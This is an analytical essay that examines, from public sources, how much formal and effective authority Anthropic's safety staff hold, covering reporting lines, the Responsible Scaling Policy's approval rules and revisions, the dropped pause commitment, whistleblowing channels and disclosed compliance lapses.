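# What outsiders can learn about the authority of Anthropic's safety staff

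## What authority means and how an outsider can test for it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude family of large language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 after leaving over disagreements about AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. The company says that safety shapes its decisions, and it employs several teams to study and reduce the risks from its models. Outsiders cannot observe its decisions about what to train or release, so they must infer how much authority the safety teams have from policies, test reports, filings, job adverts and occasional public disputes.

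### The safety groups and their reporting lines

The term "safety staff" covers Anthropic employees whose main work is assessing or reducing risks from its models. It leaves out founders and executives, however much they care about safety.

Anthropic says its alignment team works to understand the risks of AI models and to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless, while its interpretability team studies how language models work internally. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous action. Safeguards, which is closer to the product, builds the infrastructure for deployment, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains the rules for users. Anthropic described that role when it introduced a Safeguards Research Team, then led by Mrinank Sharma, to work alongside Safeguards on monitoring and on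 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions). Safeguards also brings in outside experts for in-depth tests on a range of policy topics, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

Public reporting only partly shows who manages these people. In November 2025 Observer reported that Jan Leike, who leads the work on alignment, answered to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Kaplan also oversaw the development of new models with other senior technical leaders, so Leike's manager was involved in both the research on risk and the models that pose it. In June 2026 NDTV Profit reported, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Has Only One Direct Report*, that the executive team reports to Daniela Amodei, the president, who reports to the board. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, supervises only his chief of staff. If Kaplan is on that executive team,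 which neither article settles, the head of alignment reports to the board through two founders, Kaplan and Daniela Amodei.

The Frontier Red Team has a different reporting line. On 11 March 2026, Anthropic moved it into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what the company learns about powerful AI, and Anthropic added that the Institute's findings would inform how the company acts. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* described the team's mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. A team could do all of that well without any say over a release. Even less is public about interpretability and safeguards, because Anthropic lists its research teams by subject and gives no reporting lines.

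Every public reporting line leads to a founder. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the most obvious safety powers and approves the company's periodic Risk Reports with the chief executive, may also be a founder. Kaplan has held the post since October 2024, according to *Jared Kaplan*, a page on the profile site NeuronFeed, which is a weak source. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the company's risk policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, offers some support. He found veto points for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust that elects most of the board, and named none for staff below them.

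### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, given to a named post or group by a written rule. Effective authority is the power to change what the company does when others in it want something else. An outsider can often check for formal authority by reading the rule. Effective authority can be seen only when people disagree, and companies seldom publish their disagreements.

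A group can have formal authority without real authority, or the reverse. Suppose a rule forbids any release without the signature of the head of safeguards, but any head who hesitates is out of the job within a week. The post carries a formal veto that its holder cannot use. Or suppose a company has no such rule, but the ten researchers who know a model best threaten to resign if it ships, and the chief executive holds it back. Those researchers got their way without any formal authority.

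An organisation chart is not enough to establish who has authority either. Dario Amodei formally manages only his chief of staff, but his influence extends further. NDTV Profit reports that he gives input on research direction and strategy, and spends perhaps half his time talking to staff about the company's culture.

Still, reporting lines carry some information. Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School whom the same article cites, describes a firm as a machine for processing problems, in which workers at the bottom handle routine issues and pass harder problems and exceptions upward. A dispute over whether a model is safe enough to release is one such exception. If the head of alignment objects to a release and a product executive insists on it, the organization chart at least shows who the dispute is likely to reach. Lower down, safety staff depend on the cooperation of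 people they do not manage. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the published list of its safety goals, that many of the goals need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

The founders should be considered separately because some of them would be cautious even without pressure from staff. Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei left that company in a dispute over safety. In October 2026 he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of decisions that included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biological content very strictly, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US defence department. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agreed that these decisions had cost the company a good deal. Dario Amodei remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each, and thezvi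 thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of them hidden from the public, had compelled Anthropic to act.

Even if the list shows that the chief executive made real sacrifices for safety, it does not show that his safety staff could have forced him to make them. Showing that would require a case in which he wanted to go ahead, they did not, and the company stopped. Anyone reassured by the list is trusting the founders, who keep 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

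### Six claims

The claim that safety staff have authority is too broad to check against a document, because it contains at least six narrower claims and a source can confirm one without addressing the others.

| Claim about safety staff | An example of what would confirm it |
|---|---|
| A post or channel exists | Anthropic names the person who holds the post |
| They have access to information | An outside reviewer finds that they had the final model and its full test results before the release decision |
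| Their approval is required | A written rule bars release without the signature of a named member of safety staff |
| They have changed decisions | A dated memo records their objection, and the company then drops a plan that it had already approved |
| They have resources | Audited figures show their headcount and computing budget over several years |
| They can dissent safely | People who objected on the record, and lost, still hold posts of the same rank two years later |

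The third claim describes formal authority, and the fourth comes closest to describing effective authority. The others are mostly conditions for using either kind. For example, staff will not know when to object if they never see the test results, and even those who have a veto may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs.

Readers can easily infer more from a source than it supports. In July 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts to stop its models from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The adverts are good evidence that the company wanted to fill these posts, but they don't indicate whether an analyst who finds a problem can hold up a product. Similarly, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review process before the company deploys a model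 internally, but such a review satisfies the third claim only if the reviewers can refuse deployment.

Figures on resources can also mislead. The Anthropic Institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The whole company had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the prospectus, the disclosure document for Anthropic's share sale. The first number is about 0.6% of the second, but that percentage is a poor measure of the resources Anthropic gives to safety. The two counts are half a year apart, and the Institute also employs economists and doesn't include the staff working on alignment, interpretability and safeguards.

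### The problem of unseen advice

The fourth claim matters most and is the hardest to check, because outsiders see the decision but rarely the advice that came before it. When Anthropic releases a model, the safety staff may have been satisfied with the tests, or they may have asked for two more months and been overruled. The announcement, the model and the published test scores could be identical in both cases.

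Delays are also ambiguous. A company may hold a model back because its safety staff insisted, because it lacks the computing power to serve customers, or because a government pressured it. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June until 1 July 2026 because US authorities had national security concerns. Someone who knew only the dates might have credited the safety teams.

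A long run without a visible veto does not show that the safety staff are weak. If everyone knows that the head of safeguards will refuse a certain kind of product, nobody proposes it, and outsiders see no veto. But vetoes can also be absent because staff have lost so often that they now ask only for what they expect to get. Safety staff may also disagree among themselves. If the red team is alarmed and the alignment team is satisfied, the company has no single piece of advice to follow or ignore. When an internal argument does become public, somebody chose to release it, and a company has more reason to publicize an objection it heeded than one it overrode.

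### A worked example with invented numbers

Evidence can still shift an estimate of whether safety staff can stop a release that the executives want. All the figures here are invented. A reader might start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. To update on new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the staff can stop a release divided by its probability if they cannot.

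The first piece of evidence is a system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and release reasoning. The card contains the words "reviewed and approved". Those words are 95% likely to appear if the safety staff can stop a release, and 90% likely if they cannot, since a company with powerless reviewers would still hold reviews and mention them. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the estimated probability that the staff can stop a release from 50% to about 51%. The words may be true, but they are nearly worthless as evidence of authority because they would probably appear either way.

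The next piece of evidence is a delay at commercial cost, with documents showing that safety staff asked for it. The assumed chance of finding this is 30% if safety staff can stop a release and 5% if they cannot. The first figure is only 30% because even staff with strong authority will not often need to use it in public. The ratio of 6 raises the odds that they can stop a release from 1.06 to about 6.3, and the estimated probability from 51% to about 86%.

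The estimate depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of such a delay if the staff lack the power, so that figure deserves the most scrutiny. If delays of this sort also happen for other reasons, and the true figure is 20%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate reaches only 61%. If, as in the earlier point about founders, the chief executive is so cautious that he would have ordered the delay whatever his staff could do, the two likelihoods are equal and the estimate stays at 51%. An outsider who searches and finds no such delay should lower the estimate a little, to about 44%, because the absence is 70% likely if the staff have the power and 95% likely if they do not.

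When one company writes ten system cards from one template, the same sentence in all ten is barely stronger evidence than the same sentence in the first. If each card were independent evidence, the ten together would raise the starting probability from 50% to 63%.

### Questions to ask of any source

An outsider estimates likelihoods like these mostly by asking who wrote the source, what the writer could see, what consequences the writer would face for a false statement, and whether the source is independent of the others.

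Authorship matters partly because writers adjust what they say to suit their audience. Anthropic has reason to sound careful to the public and commercially dependable to investors. thezvi thought that in its prospectus the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, a modest statement about safety in the prospectus may understate the safety staff's authority, and a boast about safety on a recruitment page probably overstates it.

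Writers can confirm only what they were able to see. A journalist who reads job adverts can establish that the posts exist. A blogger who reads the risk policy closely can establish what the rules say, but knows no more than any other reader about how the company applies them. An employee who was present when safety staff gave their advice can describe it, though perhaps only for one team and one release.

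Some false statements are much riskier for a company than others. Investors can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus, while a falsely flattering description of a research team risks some embarrassment at most. Vagueness reduces the risk further. Nobody can prove that "safety informs our decisions" is false, but colleagues could contradict a claim that a named person refused a named release on a certain date.

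Readers most often forget to ask whether sources are independent. Fortune, in *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fore, 2026), and NDTV Profit both reported that Anthropic's chief executive has a single direct report. Both articles quote him calling the arrangement "incredibly freeing", a remark he made in an interview with Bloomberg. They therefore amount to a single source on his reporting line, Amodei himself.

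## What the Responsible Scaling Policy says about who decides

Any written rule that gives Anthropic's safety staff formal authority is probably in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company makes decisions about catastrophic risk. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), took effect on 8 July. It was apparently still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no entry on the company's policy page later than the August Risk Report.

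### From draft to decision

Most of the procedure concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Subject-matter experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps and claims that need more evidence, and Anthropic usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decisions and the internal comments.

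No safety team below the RSO has a right of approval. Researchers in alignment or on the Frontier Red Team may write the draft, but the two officers can reach a different conclusion. The drafters still have some influence because they choose which evidence to present and how alarming to make it sound. An employee who thinks the report is too optimistic can say so in writing, and the officers must pass the internal feedback on to the directors and trustees even if they disregard it. But the directors normally receive it after the decision, and Anthropic does not specify whether they get every comment or a summary.

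Anthropic can release a model before a Risk Report covers it. Each report covers models deployed by a chosen date, and the company does not time the reports to coincide with launches. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has analysed before, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. Anthropic does not extend the Risk Report steps of drafting, comment and joint approval to these separate analyses.

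### When other developers' risks justify going ahead

In one situation, the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO. This applies when a model's absolute risk is high, but its low marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other developers impose anyway, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might conclude that a new model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but that a rival's model already gives almost as much.

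This exception gives directors and trustees a right to refuse, and the company has to ask them before it relies on the argument. Its weak point is the phrase "major role". Anthropic names nobody to judge whether the comparison was that important, so the people who prepare and approve the report judge this first. The chief executive and the RSO can therefore keep the decision to themselves by concluding that the model would have been acceptable without the comparison.

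If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on a comparison with rivals, its report must describe those rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected the assessment, and the benefits of continuing. A director who read this could object that the comparison had in fact been decisive, but the two officers would already have approved the report.

The exception moves the decision further up the company and gives no added authority to the staff who assess the risk. The people who decide depend on those staff for information but do not have to follow their advice.

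### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic describes the RSO as a designated member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The post carries at least six duties:

1. proposing changes to the policy when it needs them;
2. approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
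4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources;
5. receiving and dealing with reports of possible violations;
6. making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The second duty comes closest to a veto over a release. Anthropic does not define a "relevant" decision, and under the sixth duty the RSO settles such questions. An RSO could therefore insist on approving every large training run, or decide that few decisions were relevant, and comply with the text either way.

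Two people are known to have served as RSO, and both are founders. Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, held the role until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him when the company introduced version 2.0 of the policy, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan still appears to hold the role, though the evidence is the profile page mentioned earlier, which is weak. In a post of 5 November 2026, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads "much of our safety work", but he did not claim to be RSO.

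So the strongest formal power in the policy belongs to Kaplan, who falls outside the definition of safety staff. Because he also helps to oversee new models, he may be approving his own work. A co-founder is harder to ignore than a mid-level researcher with the same title would be, which is an advantage of the arrangement. But that advantage depends on Kaplan's standing in the company and his own caution, and the policy requires neither. It has no rule on who appoints or removes the RSO, or on what other jobs the RSO may hold, so Anthropic could give the post to a full-time safety researcher or to the head of sales without changing the policy.

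The policy also has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. Since the two make the final determination together, the most natural reading is that both must agree and either can block approval. If the RSO thinks a draft understates the danger and refuses to sign, the Risk Report procedure doesn't require either officer to tell the board about the deadlock, because the duty to inform it begins only after approval. The report might miss its deadline, which someone could report as a violation, but the models already on sale would stay on sale. The RSO's refusal could have more force for an unreleased model, because the RSO has a duty to approve deployment decisions. Even then, the policy would not prevent the chief executive from appointing a different RSO.

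### How decision rights changed between versions

Anthropic keeps a change log at the end of the policy, so outsiders can follow changes in who decides. The table draws on that log and on the announcement of the first version, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*.

| Version | Date | Change in who decides or who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The board approves the policy, and must approve changes after consulting the LTBT |
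| 2.0 | October 2024 | The board no longer approves tests in advance; the RSO gains duties; internal critics and outside experts comment on assessments |
| 2.1, 2.2 | March and May 2025 | None listed; the changes concern thresholds and security standards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the policy and drops its unconditional commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may consider a pause even where no specific commitment requires one |
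| 3.2 | April 2026 | The LTBT can request external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | None listed; the main changes concern a weapons threshold and reports on individual models |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees; previously all staff with regular clearance received them |

Anthropic reduced the board's part in the technical work early, explaining in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for directors to approve them beforehand. This probably gave the people who design the tests more freedom, and it is the closest thing in the log to a gain for safety staff. The other new powers went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2024 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2026, and no revision gave a safety team the right to approve or block anything.

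### The end of the unconditional commitment to pause

The largest change to staff influence came from a rule that did not mention staff. The early versions of the policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that had to be in place before models reached given levels of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the commitment, and it opens with a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

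Under that promise, the employees who tested models had some power, though no veto. If they found a dangerous capability and the protections were not ready, the company had already said what it would do. An executive who wanted to continue had to dispute the finding, claim that the protections were adequate or get the policy changed. Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, an executive can also accept the finding and argue that going ahead is still justified.

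In announcing that version, Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned from more than two years of experience and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main argument, given in the policy itself, is that a unilateral pause could leave the world less safe, because the overall risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

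Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what it had promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, participants discussed an earlier essay about this type of commitment. The essay described promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, with delays if necessary. One commenter admitted that the essay was not explicit about a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read in an exemption for times when other groups were not delaying. A counterargument in the discussion was that the essay expected such commitments to work mainly through public policy and also discussed escape clauses.

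The version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a fuller form of this defence. Its author had hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best available if it was weak. Neither hope required ironclad commitments. GovAI observes that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which gives the defence some support. But it defends the policy as a way of influencing governments, and largely gives up on commitments that hold inside the company. A safety researcher needs such a commitment to know whether a bad test result will stop a launch.

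The collective-action argument also supports a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. The company could have kept the commitment and allowed the board and the LTBT to suspend it if they found that a pause would let a reckless rival take the lead. Anthropic would then have needed evidence about competitors to go ahead, whereas under the present policy it needs such evidence before it has a duty to delay.

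Three conditional commitments now partly replace the old one. In the first two, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or are close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

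These conditions don't cover the case that motivated the change, in which a careless competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic. In that case Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so neither duty to delay applies. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgement.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, as Zinner reported from the amended prospectus. One way to meet the threshold is if AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Someone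 must therefore now decide whether a "highly capable" model is imminent and whether Anthropic has a clear lead. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, but the passages Zinner quotes do not identify who made the determination, and the company was still evaluating its implications.

Under the policy, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, and outside opinion has no formal weight in that decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July.

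Anthropic can still stop even when no commitment requires it to. It writes in version 3.4 that it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the three commitments do not cover. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He presented the delay as voluntary, and the newspaper does not connect it to any requirement of the RSP. The delay is some evidence that a company can hold back on its own, at least briefly. It also suggests that such decisions can be left to the chief executive's discretion, which grew when Anthropic removed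 the old commitment.

### Whether a policy that the company can rewrite binds anyone

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the change log. The basic rule dates from 2023, when the company described its commitments as a "current best guess" that it would build on.

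Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, so one could object that the policy binds no one, since the people it restrains can remove any commitment that becomes burdensome. Anthropic can reply that they cannot do so casually, because amendments have their own procedure and the public sees the result.

Most people in the company cannot change the RSP, including a product executive who wants to launch early. Under the policy's terms, the chief executive cannot change it alone either, because he needs the board's approval. If he and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must propose changes jointly, the RSO could also block a weaker policy, which may be a more useful power than refusing to sign a single report.

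The procedure does very little to stop the chief executive, the RSO and a majority of the board from amending the policy if they act together. The trustees have a right to be heard but cannot refuse an amendment, although they can refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Safety staff have no formal part in the process. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so employees and outsiders may not see it before then.

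The record supports both sides to some extent. The commitment to pause survived three revisions, and some later changes added constraints, such as the LTBT's power over external reviewers. But five of the eight revisions came within twenty weeks in 2026, and the first of those five removed the commitment to pause, which would have been the hardest promise for the company to keep. Anthropic removed it because it expected competitive pressure, which such a commitment exists to withstand. If the company followed its own rules, the board approved the change and the LTBT was able to comment on it, but that procedure did not preserve the commitment.

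A smaller revision shows why outsiders should read the change log closely. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the automated-research threshold as crossed if AI sped up the work but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The clarification makes the threshold harder to meet, and it came one week before the date for which METR later found a crossing plausible. A suspicious reader could suspect Anthropic of raising the threshold as it got close to meeting it, but any delay was short, since Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the revised threshold.

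The objection is therefore too strong. The RSP can bind individual managers, and anyone who compares its versions can see where the company has retreated. But it cannot stop the company's leaders and directors from jointly deciding to change course. How well it protects safety staff against a determined chief executive depends on how independent the board and the RSO are of him.

### Which of the six claims the text can confirm

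The Responsible Scaling Policy confirms the first of the six claims, that a post or channel exists. Anthropic has created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and a process for staff to report violations.

The policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve Risk Reports and certain model decisions, but it does not require approval from any safety team. The RSO's role would give safety staff formal authority if one of them held the post, but both known holders have been founders.

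The policy requires Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees (200 is under 4% of a workforce of about 5,300) and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic introduced the limit on access to the complete report because some material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The people who assess risks probably receive the complete report, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. A right to read the finished report is also different from a right to see test results before a launch.

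The policy requires the RSO to oversee the allocation of "sufficient resources", but it gives no figure for staff or computing power that outsiders could check the allocation against. Anthropic also promises to protect employees who report violations from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Readers can hold the company to these commitments, but they need evidence from employees or investigators to learn whether it keeps them.

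Outsiders cannot confirm from the policy's text that safety staff have changed a decision. The change log includes reasons for many of the revisions, but not who asked for them or who objected.

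## Compliance disclosures and internal reports of violations

Nearly everything outsiders know about whether Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) comes from Anthropic. The company has a channel for staff to report suspected breaches, keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and grades its own progress on a list of safety goals.

### How a report travels

A noncompliance report is a staff member's report that the company may have broken the RSP. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must let staff file one anonymously or under their own names. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

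Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and document the report and the findings. The board gets a quarterly update that covers both rejected and substantiated reports. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It "may" then tell the public too, but doesn't have to.

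Anthropic does not specify who decides whether a complaint is substantiated or a risk is material. The RSO probably decides by default, so a complaint that a launch broke the policy may go to the person who approved the launch. A complaint about the RSO's conduct has to reach a director, but someone must first judge whether the complaint is about that, and the RSO normally settles such questions of interpretation.

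The channel covers only breaches of the RSP. An employee could report a clear violation if Anthropic skipped an approval that the policy requires, but would probably have nothing to report if the company followed every step and reached a conclusion the employee thought reckless. More disputes have probably been of the second kind since Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause.

Staff can also raise such concerns through two other channels that Anthropic listed in July 2026 on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A suggestion forum does not give anyone the power to delay a release.

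### Changes to the channel between December 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic first published its detailed rules for these reports in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes that version. Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members, though they also seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators. People could report anonymously through NAVEX, a reporting tool. Reports went to the RSO, and reports about the RSO went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. AIWI named Jared Kaplan as the RSO, which is better evidence that he held the post than the profile page mentioned earlier.

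Anthropic released a revised version to its staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. According to its own summary, the revision expanded the reporting channels, aligned the rules with version 3.0 of the RSP and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

The informal route may be the most useful of these changes. Much of the RSP depends on words such as "relevant" and "significantly", so an employee will often be unsure whether something is a breach, and asking a question is easier than accusing a colleague. But a question might leave less of a record. Under the RSP, the board hears each quarter about reports of potential noncompliance, and it is unclear whether those include questions settled in conversation.

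The RSP now requires that a board member receive complaints about the RSO, which is stricter on paper than the December rule. The change could be small in practice, because Daniela Amodei was previously the board's contact for these complaints. If she is still a director, a report sent to her would satisfy both rules, and an employee would still be taking a complaint about one co-founder to another.

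AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. OpenAI had published its own in October 2024, after scandals that year. Anthropic did face some pressure from AIWI's own campaign for publication, which began in July 2025 and had more than 35 signatories. AIWI also stressed that the policy was partial, because Anthropic handled other kinds of misconduct under unpublished policies.

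A promise against retaliation is especially hard to assess from its text. AIWI cited figures on cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 75% of the successful cases in 2021, the insider had first raised the matter inside the company, and 95% of people in documented retaliation cases had done so. These cases come from many industries, and an employer cannot easily punish someone for a complaint it never hears about, so the figures can't be used to judge Anthropic. But they do explain why a cautious employee, before using the channel, might want to know what happened to people who had used it.

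### An employee tries the link

Some of the best evidence about how the anonymous reporting channel works in practice is older than the published policy. In an online discussion before October 2024, while Sam McCandlish was still RSO, a participant asked how the channel worked, and an Anthropic employee tried it out.

The employee could not remember the name of the internal link, searched for it, and then added alternative names so that colleagues could find it more easily. It led to a two-page policy that linked to a third-party reporting platform. The link was public, so someone could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform would let a reporter upload documents and would issue a random password for logging in later to exchange messages with whoever was handling the case. The employee stopped at the text box to avoid filing a nuisance report.

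This confirmed, more than a year before Anthropic published the policy, that the channel existed and that a member of staff could reach it. It also revealed a minor fault that a policy document would not show, which was that the link was easy to forget. The employee added that in reality they would just post a concern in a company chat channel, and that this happened now and then. If that is typical, the formal channel handles only a small share of the disagreements about safety, and a low number of reports would be weak evidence that staff rarely object.

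The same exchange revealed two weaknesses. First, staff who distrusted the RSO could report to the board, but their contact there at the time was Daniela Amodei. Another participant pointed out that this was awkward for anyone with a complaint about her brother, the chief executive. The employee agreed that it might be, and offered to suggest adding another director as an option. Second, some reports could only have been written by one person, and the employee saw no real solution for these beyond the promise of non-retaliation. This is probably worst for safety staff, since a complaint about a particular test result points to the few people who ran the test.

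The employee volunteered this account and had no grievance to report, so it is good evidence about the link and the form but almost none about what happens after someone submits a report.

### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic made its fullest admission of noncompliance on 15 October 2024, when it introduced version 2.0 of the RSP and listed four shortfalls from its first year under the policy.

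1. It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said that the extra time had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, which made the tests better.
2. It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, without updating the policy. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger, and said that the old wording was ambiguous about whether it had to make that update.
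3. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
4. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the current model and a dangerous one. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. This is easy to believe of a three-day delay, but the third item is more serious, because a test that fails to bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial error was low, and said it had disclosed the testing gaps in its internal Capability Report. Outsiders would have needed that report to check the judgement.

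Three of the four remedies involved changing the policy. Anthropic extended the evaluation interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording and replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement. For the missing techniques, it began to track such gaps systematically. These remedies are poor evidence that safety staff can enforce a rule, because after admitting that it had missed its standards, the company relaxed or clarified them in most cases. The changes may well have been sensible, since Anthropic had found that a three-month schedule led its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

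Someone must have compared the company's conduct with its policy to produce the list. Anthropic did not say who this was, whether anyone had objected when the lapses occurred, or whether anyone had asked it to hold back a model until the tests were redone. One of the two lessons it drew was that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, so it may have missed other lapses. The late evaluation suggests that the testers could take a few extra days when they needed them. To confirm that they could impose a remedy, an outsider would need a case in which they found a breach and the company delayed or withdrew something as a result.

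Anthropic added eight more entries to its update log between that review and 26 May 2026, and admitted no further lapses in them. The entry closest to describing a compliance problem is from 10 February 2026. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming increasingly hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Because of that doubt, it had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for each future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it kept that promise by publishing the report for Opus 4.6 the same day as the entry. Outsiders would still struggle to prove a violation when compliance depends on the company's subjective judgement, because a wrong judgement need not break any rule.

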